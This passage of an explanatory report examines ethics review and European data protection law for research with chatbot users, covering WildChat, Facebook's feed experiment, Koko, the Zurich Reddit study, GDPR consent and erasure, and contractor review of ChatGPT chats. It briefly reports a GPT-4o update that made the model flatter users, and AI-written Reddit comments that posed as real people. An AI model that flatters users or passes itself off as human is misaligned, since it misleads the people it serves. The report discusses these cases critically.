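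Other countries also regulate universities more closely than companies. Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, note that more than 80 countries have processes similar to the American one. In the United Kingdom, universities and research funders require ethics review for most research outside medicine, but no general law extends that requirement to companies.

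### The mixed case of WildChat

It is harder to tell whether WildChat needed IRB approval. The Allen Institute is a private nonprofit, but the paper also has authors from Cornell University, the University of Southern California and the University of Washington, and two DARPA programs supported the work. Zhao and colleagues don't mention an IRB. They write that the institute's legal team reviews every data release for compliance with data protection laws and ethical standards. Papers often leave out details of ethics review, so an IRB may have approved the project or decided it didn't need approval.

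Whether the Common Rule required a review depends partly on what the DARPA money paid for. DARPA is part of the Department of Defense, which has adopted the rule. If the grants paid for collecting the conversations, the rule would apply to any human-subjects research involved, but it might not if they paid only for the later analysis. The paper acknowledges DARPA's support for "this project" without breaking down the costs.

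Under HHS guidance, a university generally becomes responsible for a study when its staff or students interact with the subjects for research or obtain identifiable private information about them. WildChat had two lead authors, one at Cornell and one at the Allen Institute, and the chatbots ran from the institute author's account on Hugging Face. Cornell would have had more reason to review the project if its author helped run the chatbots or handled the raw logs than if she saw only cleaned data.

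Universities differ on whether people like WildChat's visitors are human subjects. Shmueli and colleagues quote University of Washington guidance that asking people what they think about something usually produces information about them. Even that broad reading may not cover WildChat's visitors, who were mostly asking for things rather than answering questions. If they were subjects, the project might still have qualified for an exemption.

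A legal team's review is no substitute for an IRB's, even when the lawyers are careful. The institute's lawyers examined releases after people had already typed their messages. An IRB would have seen the consent screens before data collection began. It might have objected that the agreement combined research with product development, or that it let the team keep data for as long as "necessary" without setting a limit. It probably wouldn't have found the phone number of a journalist's source in an early release, since no board reads hundreds of thousands of conversations. But it could have asked the team to test its privacy software on a sample before publishing anything.

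### Facebook, Koko and the University of Zurich

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds. For some users it left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others it left out some that contained negative words. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic coauthors published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. Critics complained mainly about consent. Facebook hadn't told users about the experiment, and Kramer and his coauthors treated users' acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent.

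One of the coauthors, Jeffrey Hancock, was a professor at Cornell. Cornell said its IRB had not reviewed the study because Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen only results, not data about individual users. The board had concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research. This follows the logic of the federal guidance, but Hancock had also helped design the study. A professor could therefore help plan an experiment on hundreds of thousands of people without IRB review if a company carried it out.

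In an expression of concern, the journal's editor accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but questioned whether users had given informed consent and been able to opt out. In October 2014 Facebook announced internal guidelines, training for its researchers and a panel to review sensitive studies. The 2018 revision of the Common Rule still didn't extend it to companies.

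Koko, a nonprofit, runs an online service where volunteers send short messages of support to people in distress. In January 2023 its cofounder Rob Morris announced that it had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help support about 4,000 people. Volunteers could have the model draft a reply, then edit or send it. The trial covered about 30,000 messages. Morris wrote that recipients rated these messages more highly than messages people had written alone, but that the approach stopped working once recipients learned that a machine had helped.

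Many readers concluded that Koko had hidden the machine's role from people asking for help. Morris replied that he had worded the announcement badly, that the feature was opt-in and that everyone knew about it during the few days it was live. He also said it was a product feature rather than a university study, and that a university would have treated it as exempt. Koko had already withdrawn the feature, and the criticism didn't lead to any new rule. An IRB might well have approved the trial, but it would have kept a copy of what recipients were going to see, which would have settled most of the argument.

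The University of Zurich case is more awkward for supporters of ethics review, because a committee had looked at the study beforehand. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers used AI to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members who invite others to argue against their opinions. The moderators counted more than 1,700 of these comments. The accounts posed as ordinary people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to infer the other person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. Members did not know they were arguing with software or taking part in a study, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

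The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The university then said that its faculty ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply with Reddit's rules. This advice wasn't binding. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

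The committee had identified the main problems a year before the public did, but it failed because the researchers were free to ignore it. The case therefore supports giving boards the power to refuse projects, which American IRBs already have.

### How universities classify chatbot research

American institutional review boards (IRBs) disagree about which studies they have to review. According to Kaushik and colleagues, each IRB will have to work out the status of this kind of research on its own until federal officials give explicit guidance.

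Two studies show that universities can classify similar material differently. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, studied how people use Character.AI. They collected user-written descriptions of 5.76 million chatbot characters and closely analyzed 2,468 of them, along with 2,078 Reddit posts. New York University's IRB judged the work exempt before data collection began. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots. Their university's review process classified this as not human-subjects research, because the posts were public and the researchers had no contact with the people who wrote them.

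The study by Namvarpour and colleagues therefore fell outside the rule, although it was arguably the more sensitive of the two. The researchers used software to pick out posts that teenagers had probably written, and some of the posts discussed suicide, self-harm or sexuality. But whether people count as human subjects doesn't depend on how upsetting the information about them is.

The two teams took similar precautions anyway. Both reworded the Reddit posts they quoted so that nobody could find them with a search engine, and neither named the forums in its main results. Kieserman and colleagues also had their doctoral students read disturbing material in pairs. Neither team studied private conversations with a chatbot, so these decisions are weak evidence of how a board would treat a new demo.

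*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) comes closer to that situation. Researchers at Emory University recruited 46 undergraduates to talk to four chatbots, gave each a $5 gift card for every six conversations, and published the 400 conversations. They did not seek IRB approval, reasoning that they were not investigating the students as human subjects. But the students were better informed than visitors to any of the three public demos. The researchers told them in several emails, and in a notice before every conversation, that the text would become public. They also asked the students to leave out anything identifying or damaging, and encouraged them to invent personal details if that made them more comfortable. The team tested the chatbots for offensive replies in advance and read all 400 conversations before releasing them.

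Researchers can evidently treat people well without a review board, but the weakness is that nobody else checked. An outside reviewer might have asked whether any of the students were in the researchers' own classes, since students could find it hard to refuse an invitation from their teacher.

Even when a board gives an answer, it can be hard to interpret. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's IRB had confirmed that building language datasets with crowdworkers, including experiments on how best to collect the data, was exempt from its oversight. Kaushik and colleagues consider such experiments clear cases of human-subjects research. The two positions conflict only if the board meant that the workers were not human subjects, rather than that the research involved human subjects but was exempt.

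### Review inside companies

Companies that review their research usually do it themselves, as Google did with DICES, its dataset of safety ratings. The conference that published it asked about risks to participants and IRB approval. Aroyo and colleagues answered that the consent form covered the risks and that the study was "internally reviewed at Google for safety". Two of the authors worked at British universities, but the paper doesn't mention a university review.

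That answer doesn't show who the reviewers were, whether they could have stopped the study, or whether they asked for changes. The reviewers also seem to have missed two faults in the consent form: it didn't mention offensive material, and it included a five-year confidentiality clause. Someone whose job was to represent the raters would probably have noticed both.

Microsoft Research internally reviewed the study that compared WildChat with Bing Copilot, and the review covered more than safety. Employees who review a colleague's project know the technology and can answer quickly, but they work for a company that wants the project to succeed.

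Companies sometimes seek approval from an ethics committee when they work with a university. One such committee approved OpenAI's trial with MIT on loneliness and dependence. A few weeks after publishing the results, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and its account of that release mentions no ethics committee. The update reached far more people than the trial but went through product testing alone, because OpenAI was improving ChatGPT and not formally studying anyone.

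### What conferences and journals ask

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which can reject papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a checklist in 2021 that asks about risks to participants and IRB approval. The version in use in 2026 also asks whether the researchers told participants about the risks. NeurIPS recognizes that procedures differ between countries and institutions, and expects authors to follow their own institution's rules. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, asks whether an ethics board approved the data collection or found it exempt. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) requires authors to follow local law on research with human participants and to be ready to show that they met basic ethical principles.

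The code of ethics at ICLR, another leading AI conference, seems to settle whether annotators count as human subjects, which the Common Rule leaves open. According to Hawkins and Mittelstadt, ICLR gives them as an example in the code and asks authors to assess and report whether their work needs a board's approval.

None of these rules requires every author to consult a board. In *MemArena* (2026), a test of AI systems that act as a person's memory, three unpaid volunteers judged a model's answers about invented people. The authors wrote that the risk was minimal and that they had not sought IRB review. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) marks the question about review as not applicable and says that paid annotation of this kind falls below its institution's threshold. Both answers are plausible, because the annotators were judging artificial or public material. But NeurIPS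 tells authors not to name their institution when they first submit a paper, so reviewers can't check such a claim against the institution's rules.

Shmueli and colleagues searched 6,776 papers from three top natural language processing conferences and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Fourteen of those mentioned review or exemption by an institutional review board (IRB). Hawkins and Mittelstadt later made similar counts for other conferences and for journals.

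| Where the papers appeared | Years | Papers using crowdworkers | Mentioned an IRB or similar review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, EMNLP and NAACL (language technology) | 2015–2020 | 703 | 14 (2%) |
| ICLR (AI) | 2018–2022 | 128 | 6 (5%) |
| NeurIPS (AI) | 2018–2021 | 143 | 15 (10%) |
| Springer AI journals | 2018–2021 | 275 | about 30 (11%) |
| CHI (human-computer interaction) | 2022 | 66 | 28 (42%) |
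| Springer psychology journals | 2021 | 268 | 193 (72%) |

These figures show what authors reported, which may differ from what they did. Some will have consulted a board without mentioning it, and many were paying for simple labels that may not need review. Psychologists, by contrast, nearly always use crowdworkers to study behavior, so Hawkins and Mittelstadt compared only the papers about workers' behavior. The share mentioning review was 73% in psychology, 45% at NeurIPS (10 of 22 papers) and zero at ICLR (of 9 papers). The kind of task explains only part of the gap, although the AI conference samples are very small.

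The NeurIPS checklist affected reporting of pay more than reporting of ethics review. Between 2020 and 2021, the share of crowdsourcing papers that reported what they paid rose from 12% to 54%, while the share that mentioned an IRB rose from 18% to 19%. This may be because authors can calculate an hourly wage after a study is finished, when it is too late to get a board's prior approval.

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 1,603 papers from ACL venues published between 2018 and 2025. They found that authors had become better at describing their annotators but still often left out pay, training and background. The check covered seven groups of details but not ethics review, so it doesn't show whether the figure of 14 in 703 has changed.

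Conferences review a project only after it is finished. The threat of rejection can make researchers think ahead, but it gives a company no reason to be careful if it doesn't intend to publish.

### Extending review to companies

The simplest reform would be to apply the Common Rule to everyone. In 2001, a presidential commission on bioethics recommended federal protection for participants in all research, public and private. In 2015, federal agencies proposed a much narrower extension that would have covered all clinical trials at institutions that receive federal money for research on human subjects, but they dropped it from the final rule.

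Extending the rule would close the gap that let Facebook run its experiment without an IRB. It would not cover most changes to commercial chatbots, because the rule applies only to work designed to produce generalizable knowledge. A company could avoid review by describing a test as product improvement and keeping the results to itself. This would give companies a reason to publish less, and outsiders would learn less about how chatbots affect people. Amending the definition of a human subject wouldn't solve this either, because it wouldn't change which organizations the rule binds.

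Maryland already has a broader law. Since 2002 the state has required all research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, whoever funds it, and its attorney general can ask a court to stop violations. In 2014 the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that the law covered Facebook's experiment and asked the attorney general to act. Facebook disagreed, and no court ruled on the dispute.

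If Grimmelmann and Henry are right, the law might have applied to BlenderBot 3, which was open to adults throughout the United States and so presumably had visitors from Maryland. State laws like this could influence companies everywhere, because adopting one procedure is often easier than treating one state differently. But a small research team might block visitors from Maryland instead. The law also uses the federal definitions of research and human subjects, so the uncertainty about those definitions applies to it too.

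Companies could set up independent boards voluntarily. The legal scholar Ryan Calo proposed "consumer subject review boards" in 2013. A company could also hire one of the commercial IRBs that review drug trials. These boards depend on their clients for income, which can make them lenient. In 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office made up a fake surgical gel and a company to sell it. One commercial board approved a trial of the gel on people, though two others refused. A company that is free to choose its board can keep looking until one agrees. It would be safer if someone else assigned the board, or if the board had to publish its decisions.

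Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers who apply for certain AI grants to describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines discusses the statement with them, and the university releases the money only when the panel is satisfied. The review covers long-range effects on society, which IRBs must leave aside under the Common Rule. In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. In a survey of the researchers, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These are the researchers' own opinions, so they don't show that the projects became less harmful.

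The Stanford model works because the panel controls something researchers need to begin. An AI company could copy it without waiting for a new law, by withholding computing time or access to users until a panel approves the project. The panel would need members from outside the company to avoid the weakness of Google's and Microsoft's internal reviews.

### Costs and benefits of review

Ethics review delays data collection. WildChat collected about 80,000 conversations a month on average, so a two-month wait for approval would have meant missing roughly 160,000. The team could have replaced them by running the service for longer, but it would have lost the record of how people used GPT-4 in the first weeks after its release. Delays are harder on a university team with a short grant than on a large company. Shmueli and colleagues cite critics who consider ethics review too bureaucratic for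 low-risk social science.

Boards may also lack technical knowledge. Members who are used to surveys might accept a promise to remove names without realizing that a language model can identify people from their work history. They might also ask for signed consent forms, which would attach names to otherwise anonymous conversations. The Common Rule allows boards to invite outside experts, and a university that reviews many chatbot studies could add a computer scientist to its board. Improving boards in these ways is better than leaving the decision to researchers, who have the technical knowledge but also want the study to go ahead.

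The benefit of review is hard to measure. Shmueli and colleagues cite work by Robert Klitzman, who found that glaring ethical lapses became rare after 1974, when Congress passed the law behind the present system. Public attitudes and professional training changed over the same period, so the decline can't be credited to review boards alone. Still, the three precedents suggest that reviewers can raise the right questions even in a quick review. In Koko's case, a reviewer with no understanding of GPT-3 could have asked what users would be told.

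A more fundamental objection is that research ethics applies to experiments but not to untested changes that affect more people. Michelle Meyer, a legal scholar and bioethicist, made this argument in defense of a Facebook experiment. The company was already deciding which posts people saw without knowing how this affected them, and the experiment was an attempt to find out. In 2019 Meyer and her colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants, in which many people objected to an experiment comparing two policies even though they would have accepted either policy for everyone.

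The objection applies strongly to chatbots. If a company needs approval to give half its users a more flattering model, but not to give it to all of them, it will be tempted to skip the comparison, and nobody will learn whether the change was harmful. But Meyer's argument doesn't excuse every experiment. Facebook withheld posts to see whether people's moods would change, which its users would not otherwise have experienced in the same form. The Zurich researchers invented a rape survivor, a character no forum member would have met without the study.

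Review could depend on what might happen to users, regardless of whether the company calls its work research. An outside reviewer would then have to approve any change that could affect people's mental health, or any plan to publish their conversations, whether it reached half of the users or all of them. A change such as a new font would not need approval. Companies and reviewers would argue about borderline cases, as universities do now. But a company could no longer avoid review by declining to study the effects of its product, and a small team with a harmless demo could start the same week.

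## What European data protection law requires

A company that funds its own chatbot research can usually avoid ethics review in the United States, but funding the work itself doesn't exempt it from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Since May 2018, the GDPR has applied to companies, universities and nonprofits, whether they call their work research or product improvement. It covers almost anything an organization does with personal data. Even consulting the data counts, according to the glossary in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies.

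The law also applies to organizations with no office in the EU if they offer people there a service, even a free one, or monitor their behavior there. This could include WildChat. Zhao and colleagues traced 3.58% of the traffic to Germany and 3.42% to France. Together, these shares represent about 14,000 IP addresses or 73,000 conversations in the full release, depending on which the percentages count.

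Under the GDPR's preamble, signs that an organization had Europeans in mind, such as the use of their language or currency, suggest that its website offers them a service. The fact that they can open the site is not enough. WildChat's consent pop-up was in English, and links to the chatbot spread through Reddit forums. But the team set up its privacy software to remove personal details in French, German and Italian, among other languages, so it evidently expected messages from Europeans. A regulator could decide either way, so a team in this position would be unwise to assume it is exempt. BlenderBot 3 was open only to people in the United States, so the law probably didn't cover its visitors.

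### Anonymous and pseudonymous logs

The GDPR protects information relating to an identifiable living person. A person is identifiable if the data holder or anyone else could identify them by any means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Data that was outside the law can therefore come under it as AI makes it cheaper to trace people.

European data protection law does not cover anonymous data, because nobody can reasonably link it to a person. Pseudonymous data can still be linked to a person with separately kept information, such as a list matching codes to names. The law still applies to whoever holds that list.

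AI researchers often call both anonymous and pseudonymous data "anonymous". Zhao and colleagues say they collected the WildChat conversations anonymously, and that hashed IP addresses and state-level locations make it infeasible to trace a user. But their service recorded the original IP addresses, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that an IP address can be personal data for a website that has a legal way to find out whose it is. The published text also contained names that the software for removing personal details had missed. Much of WildChat is probably pseudonymous under European law, and some of it directly identifies people.

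The court returned to the subject in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. An EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the agency could match the codes to people. The court held that the comments were personal data for Deloitte only if Deloitte could reasonably identify the people who wrote them. The agency still had to tell people that Deloitte might receive their comments. Constantin (2026) explains in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that this duty applies before any transfer and depends on what the collector, not the recipient, knows.

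The court also said that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. A thumbs-down click on a chatbot's reply expresses the user's opinion, so in Europe it is personal data as long as the user is identifiable. American researchers disagree about whether such a click is information about the user or only about the reply.

Suppose the woman who asked about ibuprofen was logged in when she complained about the answer. Her complaint is personal data for the developer. It might not be personal data for a contractor who sees only a code in place of her name, unless the text identifies her, for example by naming her pharmacist and her village.

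### Who is responsible

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. For WildChat, the controller was probably the Allen Institute, perhaps jointly with Cornell.

A company that downloads the conversations and trains a model on them becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal grounds.

The law exempts purely personal activities, so a user who seeks private advice by pasting in her sister's email about a divorce usually has no duties under it. The developer is not exempt, so it has duties to the sister even though she never visited its website.

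### Consent or legitimate interests

A controller needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. A chatbot developer will usually choose between consent and "legitimate interests", although a public university may be able to rely on its public task.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Without the requirement to be specific, an organization could get permission for something people support and use it for something they would refuse. WildChat's agreement covered research, service improvement and product development together, so visitors couldn't agree to the research alone. The GDPR's preamble lets people consent to broad areas of research when the exact purpose isn't yet known, which would help with the research but not the product development.

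WildChat's separate pop-up about publication comes closer to what the law requires, but visitors who refused couldn't use the chatbot, which is a harder problem. Under the GDPR, consent is less likely to count as freely given when a service requires it but could work without the data, and a chatbot can answer questions without publishing them. The team could reply that publication was the reason the service existed, though this is less convincing for visitors who had no other access to GPT-4.

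BlenderBot 3's pre-ticked sharing box would not have met the European standard for consent. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2019 that a box the user has to untick doesn't count as consent.

People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, so that organizations can't discourage withdrawal by making it tedious. WildChat's visitors agreed with two clicks, but to withdraw they have to contact the team and show which conversation was theirs. A demo without accounts could adapt ShareLM's identification numbers by giving visitors a code they can enter on a web page to delete their conversation. Withdrawal applies only to the future, so it doesn't make earlier training unlawful.

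The legitimate interests ground allows a developer to use personal data without asking for consent. In Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained how this ground applies to AI models. The developer must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, must need the personal data to pursue it, and must show that people's interests and rights don't outweigh it. The Board said that developing a chatbot to assist users could qualify as such an interest. It left regulators to decide in each case whether AI training is lawful on this ground.

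In the ibuprofen case, the developer has a good reason to learn from the complaint, because doing so could prevent other dangerous answers and invented complaints might not reveal the same failures. The woman might expect the company to learn from her complaint, but she would hardly expect strangers to be able to download it. The balance could therefore favor training on her conversation after removing her details, but not publishing it. She would also have a right to object, and if she did, the developer would have to stop using the conversation unless it had compelling reasons to continue.

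### Health and other sensitive information

A question about someone's own blood pressure tablets is health data. The GDPR gives special protection to such data and to information about religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, sex life and sexual orientation, among other subjects. For these special categories, a developer relying on legitimate interests also needs an exception, such as the user's explicit consent or a national or EU law that permits the research.

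The restrictions on sensitive (special-category) data are difficult to follow for anyone who collects open-ended conversations, because a user can mention an illness while asking for help with a letter. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if an organization collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the restrictions cover the whole set. Filters can remove many sensitive conversations, but a developer that removes all of them loses the medical questions its model most needs to answer safely. The European Data Protection Board did not address special-category data in Opinion 28/2024.

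On December 4, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that companies may not train on such data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several companies had promised not to use it, and talks with them were continuing.

The regulator was stricter about private messages. After it objected, several companies dropped plans to train on messages that AI agents could reach in people's email and messaging accounts. It considers such training a breach of the GDPR and a serious intrusion on users and on the people who write to them, who probably don't know an agent is involved. The regulator doesn't say in its statement whether this also applies to a message that a user pastes into a chatbot. Pasting exposes far fewer messages than giving an agent access to a whole mailbox, but the sender is just as unlikely to know.

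### What users must be told

When it collects the data, the controller must tell people who it is, what it will use the data for, which legal ground it relies on and who will receive the data. It must also explain their rights, including the right to complain to a regulator, and say how long it will keep the data or how it will decide that. WildChat's agreement covered collection, use, sharing and retention, but Zhao and colleagues don't mention a legal ground or a right to complain when they describe it. The agreement allowed the team to keep data for as long as necessary. European guidance on transparency rejects such wording because people can't tell from it when their data will be deleted.

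Controllers must normally also inform people whose data they got from someone else, such as the sister in the pasted email. They are excused, particularly in research, if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, as it might for a team that has removed the sister's address. They must then protect those people in other ways, for example by publishing a notice.

### What the research provisions relax

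Research has a broad meaning under the GDPR and, according to its preamble, includes technological development and privately funded work. A company could therefore rely on the research provisions for a real study of chatbot safety, though probably not for every product update.

The GDPR's research provisions let an organization reuse data it collected for another purpose and keep it for longer than usual. They also limit the right to erasure where deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Under Article 89, national law can restrict some other rights on similar grounds, including people's rights to see their data and to object to its use. German and French users of the same demo may therefore have different rights.

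In return, Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers must use no more personal data than they need, and must use pseudonymous or anonymous data if that is enough for the study. A team studying how people reword their requests might need to link one person's chats, but not to know that person's browser version.

Researchers still need a legal ground for processing personal data. A university that planned to publish every conversation would also have to explain why researchers couldn't use the data under controlled access instead.

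### Erasure after release or training

A person can ask a controller to erase her data if, for instance, she withdraws her consent and the controller has no other legal ground for keeping it. If the controller has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data that she wants copies and links removed. For a downloadable dataset, this could mean publishing a list of the ID numbers of deleted conversations and writing to everyone who registered for access. The law doesn't require the research team to contact people it can't reach, such as those who got a copy from someone else.

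Other legal proceedings can also interfere with deletion. In a copyright dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI said the newspaper had at first wanted to stop users from deleting their chats. OpenAI said it had fought this and restored users' ability to delete chats.

Erasing personal data from a trained model is harder, because deleting a conversation from the training data only affects models trained later. Under Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could obtain people's data from it, whether deliberately or through ordinary questions. The GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymous model itself. If the model isn't anonymous, a person's rights may extend to it, and the developer might have to block certain outputs or retrain it.

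The Board added that regulators can order a developer to delete unlawfully processed data or, in serious cases, the model. Deleting a model because one person withdrew her consent would be disproportionate, but the possibility of such an order gives a developer a strong reason to establish its legal grounds before training.

### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month. In December 2024 the regulator announced a €15 million fine. Constantin reports that €9 million of the fine was for processing data without an adequate legal ground. The regulator also ordered six months of public information advertising on Italian television and radio.

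The main complaint was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data before deciding on a legal basis for doing so. A developer that collects conversations first and looks for a legal basis later takes the same risk. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, so the decision shows how one regulator read the law and shouldn't be treated as final.

### Project Lily

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) is based on leaked internal documents, real prompts and a person who worked with them. The contractors rated and criticized ChatGPT's replies, partly to make it less flattering and to stop it presenting itself as human. They sometimes saw whole conversations, including sensitive personal information.

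The contractors didn't see usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. According to Constantin, reviewers could also see a summary of the chatbot's memories of the user, which sometimes showed what the user had used it for and where they might live. Such a summary could help identify someone whose prompt alone reveals little.

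Whether OpenAI had properly told its users is in dispute. When 404 Media asked where it had done so, OpenAI didn't answer, and it pointed to a help page only after the report appeared. The person who worked with the prompts didn't think users knew. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action that two users have since filed in the United States. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. No court has yet upheld these allegations.

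The GDPR allows human review of chats, and safety work would suffer without it because people catch mistakes that automatic graders make. But for chats from people in the EU, OpenAI would need a legal ground, and a further exception if the chats contained health or other special-category data. It would also have to tell users who receives their conversations.

Constantin argues that under *EDPS v SRB*, OpenAI's duty to inform users arose when it collected their chats, even if no contractor could recognize anyone, and that this settles the important point. The ruling does prevent OpenAI from using the fact that reviewers see no names as an excuse, but it leaves open how explicit the notice must be. The GDPR lets a controller name categories of recipients, so OpenAI could argue that a general reference to service providers is enough. Critics could reply that the information must also be fair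 and easy to understand, and that the term "service providers" wouldn't lead users to expect a stranger to read about their marriage.

The critics have the better argument. OpenAI calls users' chats some of the most sensitive data in their digital lives, and if it relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, the balance between its interests and users' rights depends partly on what users expect. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by adding a sentence beside the training setting saying that people may read some chats. Google's Gemini already shows a similar notice. Anthropic also uses human reviewers, but it told 404 Media that they see chats only from users who have turned on its training setting, and that it removes account identifiers first.

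### Proposed changes to the law

The European Commission proposed changing the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. Under the proposal, information wouldn't be personal data for an organization that couldn't reasonably identify the person it describes, even if somebody else could. A company that received coded chat logs could more easily treat them as not covered by the GDPR.

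The EU's member states didn't accept the new definition. They agreed a negotiating position on October 21, 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the current definition and adds standards for pseudonymous data. It would also make AI training easier. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) summarizes the result as more AI training and less data protection.

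noyb's *AI*, from an Austrian privacy group, says member states "passed" the change, but they have agreed only on what to seek in negotiations with the European Parliament. Parliament is itself divided. noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package, and Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Parliament's talks paused because of a split in its largest group. As of early December 2026 the EU has not adopted the changes, so developers still have to follow the existing definition.

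### The Common Rule and the GDPR compared

| | Common Rule | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Mainly institutions with federal research money | Nearly any organization that handles personal data within the law's reach |
| What it covers | Research on human subjects | Identifiable people's data, for almost any purpose |
| Check before launch | An IRB, unless the study is exempt | The developer's own assessment if the risk is high; it must consult the regulator if it can't reduce the risk |
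| Permission | Informed consent, unless exempt or waived | Consent or another legal ground |
| Sensitive subjects | The board weighs the risks | Special restrictions with listed exceptions |
| Changing one's mind | A right to stop taking part | Rights to withdraw consent, object and request erasure, with exceptions for research |
| Harmful replies | The board weighs the risk to users | Mostly outside the law |
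| Penalties | Suspension of the research or loss of federal funding | Orders, compensation, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The GDPR would give the woman with the ibuprofen question more control over the record of her conversation, while an IRB would be more likely to ask what happens if the chatbot's answer is wrong. An American university that opens a demo to Europeans may have to satisfy both. IRB approval wouldn't give the university a legal ground under the GDPR, and a consent form that meets the American rules could still fail in Europe if withdrawing is harder than signing up.
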